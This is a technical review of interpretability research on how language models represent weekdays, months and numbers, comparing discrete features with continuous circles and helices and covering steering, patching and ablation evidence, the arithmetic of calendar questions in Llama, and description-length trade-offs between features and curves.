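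The effect along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral. It is much smaller in the other directions, and it disappears in GPT-2 XL. The evidence that the gaps are generally unusual places for an activation is therefore weaker than the evidence that the later layers sort positions on the ring into seven groups.

The weekday words in the output are discrete by nature, and they amplify the steps but don't fully explain them. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all the weekday tokens from the output, the signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of other tokens, and the tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern had nothing to do with weekdays.

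### What could occupy the gaps?

Flat stretches don't rule out a continuous variable, since a model could represent positions between days and respond to them unevenly. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that should produce such positions, the most obvious being time of day. If the ring represented time continuously and each day's average corresponded to noon, midnight would lie about 26 degrees away, halfway to the next day.

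They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock hours. The model represented the hour clearly, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The main direction for the hour was at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside it.

The small shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen also appeared, with early hours moving the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But no clock time moved it more than 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. The earlier interpretation of these shifts as a continuous clock therefore looks doubtful.

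A steering test makes that interpretation even less likely. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's predicted hour. They then steered the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. On a continuous clock, this should shift the predicted hour by up to twelve hours. It moved by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large change along the model's own early–late direction, which lies outside the ring, moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama evidently represents the hour and the day as separate variables.

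The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts that divide confidence between two days in different proportions, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They read the activation at the full stop. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved inwards along the spoke of one of them rather than around the ring towards the other. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When a prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

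If half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their average misleadingly points towards Tuesday, although none of them is there. Gupta and colleagues separated the two groups before averaging. This worked cleanly for days two or three apart, but the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly, so the uncertainty result is least clear for pairs such as Monday and Tuesday.

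Wurgaft and colleagues had already seen something similar in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Bigger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed a series of circles along a curved, cylinder-like surface. Steering around a circle changed the day, and moving to another circle changed the model's confidence, so uncertainty had its own dimension in that experiment too.

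Gupta and colleagues also examined web text, in case something they had not thought of filled the gaps there. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and set aside a third of them to locate the ring. In the rest, each day's activations were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 of the ring's radius from that day's average, while the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. On a plot, the gaps looked well filled.

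Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. The researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the seven weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any shift that all the days share, but it would preserve a rotation around the ring, which one would expect if the preceding text set the time of day. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and seven separate clusters appeared, with little sign of rotation.

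### How both results can be true

The two teams' steering results look contradictory because they come from different places in the model. The activation on the weekday token at layer 2 represents the day in the question, while the activation on the last token at layer 28 represents the answer. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the calendar questions and found the same contrast. Steering at the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position did nothing until layer 18, then worked increasingly well, reaching 83% at layer 31.

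The number of layers after the steered one also matters. Suppose that moving from Monday to Tuesday changes Monday's lead over Tuesday evenly from +4 to −4 logits, and that no other word competes. Monday's probability is 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, and 12% three quarters of the way, so the change looks smooth. If later layers multiply the lead by four, Monday's probability is 99.97% a quarter of the way along and 0.03% three quarters of the way, so the change looks abrupt. Both cases blend the same two states. Late steering produces the smooth version because few layers remain to amplify the difference.

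No output word means "between Monday and Tuesday", so the output can show at most a mixture of the two days. A smooth shift of probability from Monday to Tuesday therefore isn't evidence of a state with that meaning.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a long random walk through it. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along the sheet moved the prediction smoothly from one square to the next, and the researchers could change the row without changing the column. Distances on the activation sheet and the output sheet correlated at 0.99, as they did for weekdays. But the grid has no positions between its squares, so neither the smooth steering nor the high correlation can depend on meaningful points in between.

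The results support steering along a curve as a method of control. Even if the weekdays are seven separate states, a path through them in the right order will avoid the jumps that a straight line causes. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account by the team behind the curve-steering study, describes the weekday activations as seven clusters with a path fitted through them. The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret the path between the clusters.

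*MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model, has a related limitation. It samples points along splines, steers the model with each one, and checks whether the outputs contain only valid examples of the concept and cover its full range. These checks can detect a spline that produces nonsense. But if a point between Monday and Tuesday produces text about Monday, the output still counts as a valid weekday, so a spline could get a perfect score even if the model has only seven separate states.

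Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. A concept with seven discrete names is especially likely to produce seven discrete states. At layer 2 this is almost unavoidable, because the activation on a weekday token still depends heavily on which of the seven words it is. Nobody fully understands why some regions have low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks places that ordinary inputs reach. The high sensitivity in the gaps could be partly due to the spline, which might take the wrong route between the averages. The researchers also studied only one ring and ran most of their tests in one model.

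Members of both earlier teams commented on a draft of the preprint, but neither team appears to have published a reply. For now, the evidence favours seven states for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral has the same pattern of sensitivity, but the main tests of time, uncertainty and web text were run on Llama.

Nobody has run the same tests on months, which would be a harder case for the discrete view because dates supply natural positions between them. If the month circle were continuous, "1 March" should lie about 15 degrees before the middle of March, and "31 March" about 15 degrees after it. Alternatively, the model might represent the day of the month in a separate direction, as Llama does with the hour. A month circle that comes from the statistics of text is compatible with either arrangement.

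As in the clock example, order, use and continuity are separate properties in these models. GPT-2's circle is ordered, but the model doesn't use it. Llama and Mistral have ordered circles and use them, regardless of how they carry out the addition, but this doesn't make the circles continuous.

### What a true scalar can show

Much better tests are possible when a quantity has real values between the observed ones. The simplest is to give the model inputs at those values. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses three sequences of 11 images that gradually change from yellow to red, from a line to a square, and from a standing man to a lying one. The model's representations of the images were consistent with a continuous change. Three sequences are a small sample, and the result covers only how the model represents the images, not how it uses those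 representations. But every position between the endpoints came from a real image, whereas the points between weekdays on a spline are only interpolated.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small network trained to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car in a valley. The car can be anywhere along the slope, so frames from 100 runs cover the whole range of positions. The researchers divided this range into 100 bins, fitted a curve to the bin averages and steered from one position to another in 20 steps. When they steered along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving steadily up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end.

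They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and output curves here as well. That figure is weak evidence, because they calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations and the bin averages. The pictures are better evidence. When the researchers steered to the point for a car halfway up the slope, the network produced that car rather than a faint mixture of two cars.

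Researchers could make the same distinction in a language model using character counts. They could fit a curve to the average activations at 10, 20, 30 characters and so on, leaving out every count between them. The curve would predict where the activations at 45 characters lie, and researchers could compare that prediction with real activations from ordinary text. The Anthropic team's substitutions in Haiku used each count's own average, so they didn't test such a prediction.

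A more demanding test would move the model's state to the predicted point and check its behaviour. Suppose the line limit is 50 characters. At a count of 45, a word that adds three characters fits and a word that adds eight does not. Both fit at 40 and neither fits at 50. A blend of the states for 40 and 50 should therefore give the same uncertain prediction for both words. Only a state that the model treats as a count of 45 should accept the short word and break the line before the long one. This test isn't possible for weekdays, because no calendar question has an answer that is right halfway between Monday and Tuesday and wrong for both days.

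Measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in position could also help. If Haiku used its ten position features as ten separate states, the output should change slowly near each feature's peak and quickly between peaks. If it used the whole curve, the rate of change should depend on the distance from the line limit and have no particular relation to the peaks. Neither the Haiku study nor the studies of open models report this measurement.

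## Is arithmetic done by many narrow neurons or by one rotation?

Addition is a better test case than the calendar because researchers have described it both ways in some of the same models. In October 2024, Nikankin et al. argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models add by rotating numbers around circles. Both teams studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and at least one Llama 3 model. A later study of calendar questions shows that the second description can include part of the first.

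### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers that the model treats as single tokens. They found by patching that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards.

Few neurons in those layers matter for arithmetic. The model still answered correctly when all but 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were held at their average activity. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

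The researchers then plotted each neuron's response against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of those results. Others respond to even numbers, certain digit patterns, or two equal numbers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

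To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the prompts that activate it most with the prompts that a given rule should cover. If the overlap was above 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implement at least one rule. The researchers devised the categories by looking at plots and acknowledge that this may have imposed human ideas on the model.

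They also switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. This lowered accuracy on the prompts that type covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In a second test, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt. Switching off neurons whose rules covered the prompt lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number whose rules did not. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules covered the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

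These experiments show that the neurons matter and roughly when each one does, but not that their rules are unrelated. Ten neurons that each respond to results ending in a different digit could implement ten separate rules, or they could sample a single variable, the last digit, at ten values.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the way models represent a single number. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the leading principal component also rises almost steadily. The researchers therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

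$$h(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big]^{\mathsf T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where the matrix $C$ converts the nine terms in the brackets into a vector in activation space. With one period, this is an ordinary helix. With four, each number has a position on four circles and a height along a line. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

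They tested the fit by patching activations. For 27 + 15, for example, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix position for 27, and measured how much the logit for 42 rose. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation for the original first number raised the correct answer's logit by an average of 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much harm as removing the whole activation.

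The researchers also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, and it still did better than PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Positions between the fitted values are therefore usable on the helix, but nobody has shown this for the weekday circle.

The helix doesn't capture everything about a number. It did better than the principal components when GPT-J had to subtract 23, but worse when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x - a = 0$.

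### Adding by rotation

The idea of addition by rotation came from much smaller networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around to zero after a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. They concluded that the networks place numbers on circles and add their angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this method the "Clock" and found that some networks use a different one, which they called the "Pizza".

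The Clock algorithm relies on two identities:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

To add 27 and 15 on the circle with period 10, each unit counts as 36 degrees. The number 27 is then at 972 degrees, which is 252 degrees after two full turns, and 15 is at 540 degrees, or 180. The coordinates of the sum are

$$\cos(x+y) = (-0.31)(-1) - (-0.95)(0) = 0.31,$$
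$$\sin(x+y) = (-0.95)(-1) + (-0.31)(0) = 0.95.$$

That point is at 72 degrees, the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 15 is at 54 degrees. Adding these angles gives 151.2 degrees, the position of 42. Since the smaller circle has already fixed the last digit, this angle only has to be accurate to within 18 degrees to separate 42 from 32 and 52. Both circles place 42 and 142 at the same point, so telling them apart requires the linear part of the helix.

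This tolerance may explain why models use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to add numbers along it. On sums with answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The 0.3% of the variance that the line leaves unexplained corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 over this range, and a sum has to be accurate to within half a unit.

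In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Proposed step | Evidence | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Each number lies on a helix at its own token | Fitted helices can stand in for the activations | Yes, in all three models |
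| Attention heads copy both helices to the final token | 20 of 448 heads produce 84% of the heads' total effect, and helices fit their outputs | Yes, in GPT-J |
| The final token contains a helix for the sum | A fitted helix can stand in for the activation | Yes, but the effect is weaker in Llama |
| MLP neurons read the helices | Fitted periodic inputs to the neurons give about 75% of the performance of the real ones | Yes, in GPT-J |
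| The MLPs combine sines and cosines as in the identities | None | No, this is a hypothesis |
| Later MLPs convert the sum into an answer | Their outputs directly affect the answer | Yes, but simple waves do not describe the conversion well |

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric calculation that would perform the rotation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. A model that looked up the answer 42 in a table and then encoded it on a helix would pass most of the other tests. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar number representations can differ fundamentally in functional structure, and that several strategies work for adding single-token numbers.

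This account fits Llama least well. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than it did of the other two models', and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms. They suspect the reason is its different type of MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input.

### August plus six is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested it on similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and on plain sums up to 100 + 100. When offsets were at most one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

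Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, not by rotating 30 degrees per month around the circle on which it stores them. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

They first located where the addition happens using distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace of the activation to contain one variable, such as the starting month. If the subspace contains the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October.

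Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the final token, swaps of this kind worked in 93% to 99% of held-out calendar cases, both for the starting value and for the offset. Just after the MLP, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swaps of the answer now worked in 85% of cases for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks. Plain addition showed the same change at the same place, although the two numbers were harder to separate before the MLP (62% and 64% success). Much of the computation that combines the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP in all four tasks.

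The researchers then patched the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, and the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, this kind of patching worked at least 40% of the time for every calendar task. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

In the reverse patch, copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both forms as correct, patches from months gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time and never produced the name of a month. Questions whose answer was March could give either 3 or 15, depending on the starting month and the offset. These numbers would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so at this stage the model cannot be using only a position on that circle.

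Llama has trouble with questions such as "twenty months after October". When it got month questions wrong, patching still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions, so the model can often do the addition but then fail to find the month.

The circle of months is present on the token for the starting month, and Engels and colleagues found that changing the position on this circle changes the answer. At the final token, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. The weekday circle that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 therefore also appears after the addition. The visible circles may help identify the input and express the output, but the addition uses other circles.

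### Twenty-eight neurons and six periods

To find those other circles, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to the calendar questions at layer 18, the sums fell on circles with base-10 periods, even though the tasks have cycles of 7, 12 and 24.

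For August plus six, the circle with period 10 narrows the sum to 4, 14, 24 or 34, and the circle with period 20 narrows it to 14 or 34. Those two are 144 degrees apart on the circle with period 50, so even a rough reading identifies 14. No sum in the month task exceeds 36, so a period of 100 is unnecessary, and the directions for that period contribute little to the calendar tasks.

The researchers steered the model by using the probe directions to set the angles on the circles to those of another sum, then checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, setting the sum to 6 should produce "June" for any month question. The steering worked on average for all four tasks, but results varied by prompt. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

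Feucht and colleagues then scored each layer-18 neuron by how much its output direction overlaps with the subspace that contains the sum, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a direction entirely inside it. For plain addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. These 28 include all the neurons they identified for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. They chose the cut-off by eye, so 28 is not an exact count of the neurons that take part.

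The table gives accuracy with only these neurons active in the layer-18 MLP, and with only these neurons switched off. The rest of the model ran normally. Calendar offsets are at most one cycle. The normal accuracies differ slightly from those above because they come from the ablation experiment.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
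| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution. The model also has other ways to add, since its accuracy without these neurons stays well above chance. When they were the only active neurons in the MLP, most of the additional errors in plain addition involved large numbers, so the set probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

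Each of the 28 neurons responds at one of the six periods, and its output overlaps most with the plane of the circle that has the same period. Neurons with different periods have perpendicular outputs. Each neuron's output has a fixed direction and is scaled by the neuron's activity. Within a group of neurons that share a period, the outputs add up to a vector that points at the right remainder. Georgopoulos and colleagues used the same sum to recover the direction of a monkey's arm movement from broadly tuned cells.

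The simplest group has two neurons with a period of 2. One responds when an odd number is added to an even one, and the other only when both are even. Switching off just these two moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side, which have the wrong parity. The neurons with longer periods therefore determine the approximate answer, and those with short periods help distinguish it from adjacent months.

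### How a rotation can look like a bag of rules

Individually, these neurons look like entries in the bag of heuristics. For one neuron with a period of 5, the model multiplies two readings of the input. In the hours task, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. A researcher who examined only this neuron could reasonably call it a rule for one kind of problem.

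A short calculation shows how such rules can add up to a rotation. Suppose that a neuron multiplies a wave in the starting value by a wave in the offset. Then

$$\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\big[\cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)\big].$$

The neuron's output contains a useful term that depends on the sum and an unneeded term that depends on the difference. A second neuron that computes $-\sin x\sin y$ has the same sum term, but its difference term has the opposite sign, so adding the two outputs gives exactly $\cos(x+y)$. Each neuron alone responds to particular combinations of inputs, but together they compute one of the two coordinates of the rotated point.

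Real neurons are less tidy, because the gate that produces one of the two readings suppresses most negative values. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting value and the other mainly for the offset. Feucht and colleagues suggest this helps the model combine the two values, but they do not claim to have isolated the identity. In plain addition, all 28 use both readings for both numbers, so it is less clear how they multiply them. The step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find is now narrowed down to a few neurons, but not fully explained.

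Comparing accuracy on covered and uncovered prompts after switching off one type of neuron also doesn't distinguish separate rules from samples of a circle. Imagine ten neurons spaced evenly around the last-digit circle, each responding in proportion to the cosine of its distance from the current digit and not at all beyond 90 degrees. If we remove the neuron for digit 2, the combined vector for sums ending in 2 keeps its direction but becomes 40% shorter. This makes the answer less secure, as damage to a rule for "ends in 2" would. But the vectors for sums ending in 1 and 3 also tilt away from 2, by about 14 degrees, and separate rules would give no reason for this tilt. A better test would be to check whether the errors on neighbouring sums lean away from the missing digit.

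Some of the rules are hard to compress this way. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 can't be a sample of the circle with period 100, because it would then also respond to results between 50 and 80. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* used numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark kept every sum below 200, so the larger range may require variables that the helix lacks. The fitted formula also has no obvious place for neurons that respond when two numbers are equal, because it has terms for each number and their sum but not their difference. The evidence for a single rule is much weaker for multiplication and division than for addition.

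Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) later extended the classification of neurons to other kinds of prompt. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, they gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The important neurons for the three formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 in each layer, and the shared neurons fell into the same families of rules in every format. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a format where the model succeeded into one where it had failed corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction.

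That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already readable, so the transfer may just deliver the answer. The shared neurons fit both accounts, since either one set of circles or one set of rules could serve every format. Feucht and colleagues similarly found that their 28 neurons mattered for reworded calendar questions, even where Llama's accuracy fell sharply, as it did to 19% when the month question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth.

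For addition in Llama, we can therefore reasonably replace much of the bag of narrow neurons with a single description, in which the model adds angles on each of six circles. PCA most readily shows a different curve. Someone who found the circle of months and inferred that the model rotates it by 30 degrees per month would predict most of the answers correctly but be wrong about how the model computes them.

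### What the base-10 account leaves open

Llama is much less accurate on questions like "four months after November", where the sum goes past the end of the cycle, than on questions like "four months after January". A rotation around the months' circle would make the two equally easy. With offsets of up to two cycles, Llama answered 100% of month and hour questions and 95% of weekday questions correctly when the sum stayed within one cycle. When the sum went past the end, accuracy fell to 55% for months, 61% for hours and 65% for weekdays.

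If the model adds first and converts afterwards, some loss of accuracy would be expected on larger sums, because only those need to wrap around. But Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February, so the errors remain unexplained. A weighted sum of waves with periods of 5, 10, 20 and 50 doesn't repeat every twelve steps, so the conversion needs more than a linear readout of the circles. It could be a table, with one entry for 14, another for 15 and so on, in which case the computation may combine a compact rule for addition with a list of separate cases. Accuracy fell from 68% for sums in the second cycle of months to 31% in the third, which would fit a table whose higher entries were rarely used in training, but nobody has tested this.

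It is easier to understand why the answer is sometimes 100 too large, as when August plus six came out as 114. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are small. A patch from such a question might then add no information about the hundreds to the addition problem. This explains why 114 becomes more likely, but not why 14 is more likely than 114 in some cases and less likely in others.

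Steering worked well only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. If the six circles contained everything that later layers use to determine the sum, changing the angles without enlarging the circles should be enough. Feucht and colleagues conclude that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Other directions in layer 18, or information that later layers collect separately, could still push the output toward the original answer.

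Weekdays raise a further problem because they have no agreed numbering. Patches from weekday questions into addition gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. For steering, the researchers got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0, and said they had no good explanation. The two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, which is equivalent to 0 under the periods used to steer weekdays (2, 5 and 10). The reason Llama would start the week at 5 is still unknown.

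The detailed evidence also comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test "four months before July" or ask how far apart two months are. The models in these studies treat small numbers as single tokens, whereas a model that reads and writes one digit at a time has to handle carries between columns.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied that kind of problem by having Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the amount carried from the columns to the right as a continuous quantity, then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount reaching the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. Noise in the estimate would be most likely to change the carry when the amount is close to a whole number, and the model's errors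 do cluster there. On a plot of the last layer, activations also move towards the next digit as the amount grows. This could reflect a continuous carry, but so close to the output it might also be a mixture of two candidate digits. The same ambiguity affects late steering between weekdays.

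## When does one rule replace a family of features?

Describing addition in Llama-3.1-8B as angles on six circles is shorter than listing 28 narrow neurons one by one. But a shorter description is only better if it predicts the model's behaviour about as well. The argument for replacing a family of features with one rule has three premises:

1. The features lie on a curve that a short formula describes.
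2. The weights leading into and out of the features vary along the curve by the same formula.
3. Whatever the formula leaves out has little effect on what the model does.

If all three premises are true, the curve and its rule give a shorter account that is nearly as accurate as the list. But each premise can fail on its own. A shuffled clock face, for example, still forms a circle but needs a table to convert hours into positions. If the hours were in order but the model had to name the person on duty at each hour, the order wouldn't help, because the outgoing weights would have to link twelve positions to twelve unrelated names. The third premise fails for GPT-J's numbers, where a straight line explained 99.7% of the variance but gave the wrong answer to most sums.

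### What each description costs

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits it takes to write down the explanation, plus the number it takes to correct its mistakes:

$$L = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{corrections, given the rule}).$$

The second term is needed because a very simple rule can be wrong almost everywhere. We have to count bits instead of parameters because a single number with enough decimal places could encode a whole table.

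A full table of how strongly one of Haiku's boundary heads responds to every combination of 150 character counts and 150 line widths would have 22,500 entries. If ten features represent the count and ten represent the width, there are only 100 interactions between them. If each quantity instead lies on a curve in six dimensions, the six-by-six matrix that aligns the two curves has 36 numbers.

The totals of 100 and 36 are incomplete because a reader also needs to know how strongly each feature responds at each count, or where each count lies on the curve. The totals in the next table include this information.

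| Description | Numbers to convert counts and widths | Numbers to compare them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Features with tuning curves listed value by value | 3,000 | 100 | 3,100 |
| Features with tuning curves given by a centre, width and height | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Curves listed point by point | 1,800 | 36 | 1,836 |
| Curves given by a formula with three waves | 6 | 1 | 7 |

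In the last row, the response to count $i$ and width $k$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{3} A_m\cos\big(\omega_m(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which needs three amplitudes, three frequencies and one offset. The twist then turns each of three planes by an angle that follows from the offset $\varepsilon$, so the other 35 numbers in the matrix are unnecessary.

The saving therefore depends on whether the curves have formulas. Without formulas, describing them takes more than ten times as many numbers as describing features with simple tuning curves. Their smoothness doesn't reduce the total, because we would still need exactly 1,836 numbers if we relabeled the 150 counts in random order.

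Much of the saving also comes from symmetry rather than curves. If the response depends only on $k - i$, a plain table needs 299 entries, one for each difference from −149 to 149. That is almost 99% smaller than the original table, and the wave formula then compresses the remaining entries.

Corrections can quickly make the formula longer than the features it replaces. At eight bits per number, the formula takes 56 bits and the features with simple tuning curves take 1,280. Each correction adds about 22.5 bits, of which 14.5 identify one of the 22,500 entries and eight give its new value. The formula is therefore no longer the shorter description if it needs 55 more corrections than the features do, or about one for every 400 entries.

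The real curve departs from a simple wave formula, since Haiku's position features widen at higher counts. One extra parameter that stretches the scale might fix this more simply than hundreds of separate corrections. But if the same stretch applied to both curves, a fixed turn would represent more characters on a wide line than on a narrow one. The revised formula would then predict that a boundary head's preferred distance from the margin grows with line width, which researchers could check.

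The count also leaves out where the features and curves are in the activation space. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, specifying six axes for each of the two curves takes 49,152 numbers, while specifying ten feature directions for each of the two quantities takes 81,920. Both totals are far larger than anything in the table. They matter to someone who has to rebuild the mechanism from the description alone, but much less to someone who already has the model's weights and can compute the directions. Anyone comparing description lengths therefore has to state what the reader already has.

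### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that features and curves are dual descriptions of the same object. In their view, the activities of the ten features describe Haiku's character count completely, apart from reconstruction error, and the interactions between features describe what a boundary head does. The count can also be described as a position on a curve, which the head twists.

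We can write the link between the two explicitly. Let $u_p$ be the direction of count feature $p$ in the six-dimensional space, $v_q$ the direction of width feature $q$, and $T$ the twist. The interaction between the two features is

$$I_{pq} = u_p^{\mathsf T}\,T\,v_q.$$

The directions and the twist determine all 100 interactions. If each set of ten directions spans the six dimensions, the directions and the interactions also determine the twist. The 100 interactions then contain only 36 independent numbers, and the other 64 are redundant, which is a small example of the complexity tax.

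The researchers regard any true and understandable description of a model's computation as a considerable achievement, and dictionary learning can find features automatically. But they argue that stopping at a list of features, even an accurate one, makes our understanding of the model needlessly complicated when there is more structure to find. It becomes even more complicated when an SAE spreads a curve across many redundant features.

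For a single prediction, however, the features may be the shorter description. Usually only two count features are active at a time. If the same is true of the width features, only four of the 100 interactions affect that prediction, so a reader who wants to know why the model broke one line doesn't need the whole curve. The curve is shorter when the explanation has to cover every count and width.

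The two descriptions also differ on untested cases. If weekdays lie on a continuous circle, positions between the days should mean something, which doesn't follow from a list of seven weekday features. For weekdays in Llama, the evidence favours seven separate states, so the continuous description would be simpler but partly wrong. The duality is most convincing for character counts, because many values in real text fall between the peaks of the features.

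Gurnee and colleagues needed the features to find the curve. They saw dozens of features that were vaguely about newlines and couldn't tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only after they tested the features on synthetic text with known line widths. They describe the result as an existence proof rather than a general method, and suggest that some families may need other kinds of simplification, such as a hierarchy.

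### Curve detectors as rotated copies

The duality argument starts from the representation and then moves to how the weights act on it. In image networks, researchers have compared the weights of whole families of neurons directly. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds most to curved lines at a particular orientation and gradually less as the orientation changes. When the researchers rotated images that strongly activated one neuron, the others responded in turn.

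Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe such families as equivariant, like the ring of heading cells in attractor models. In general, a function $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

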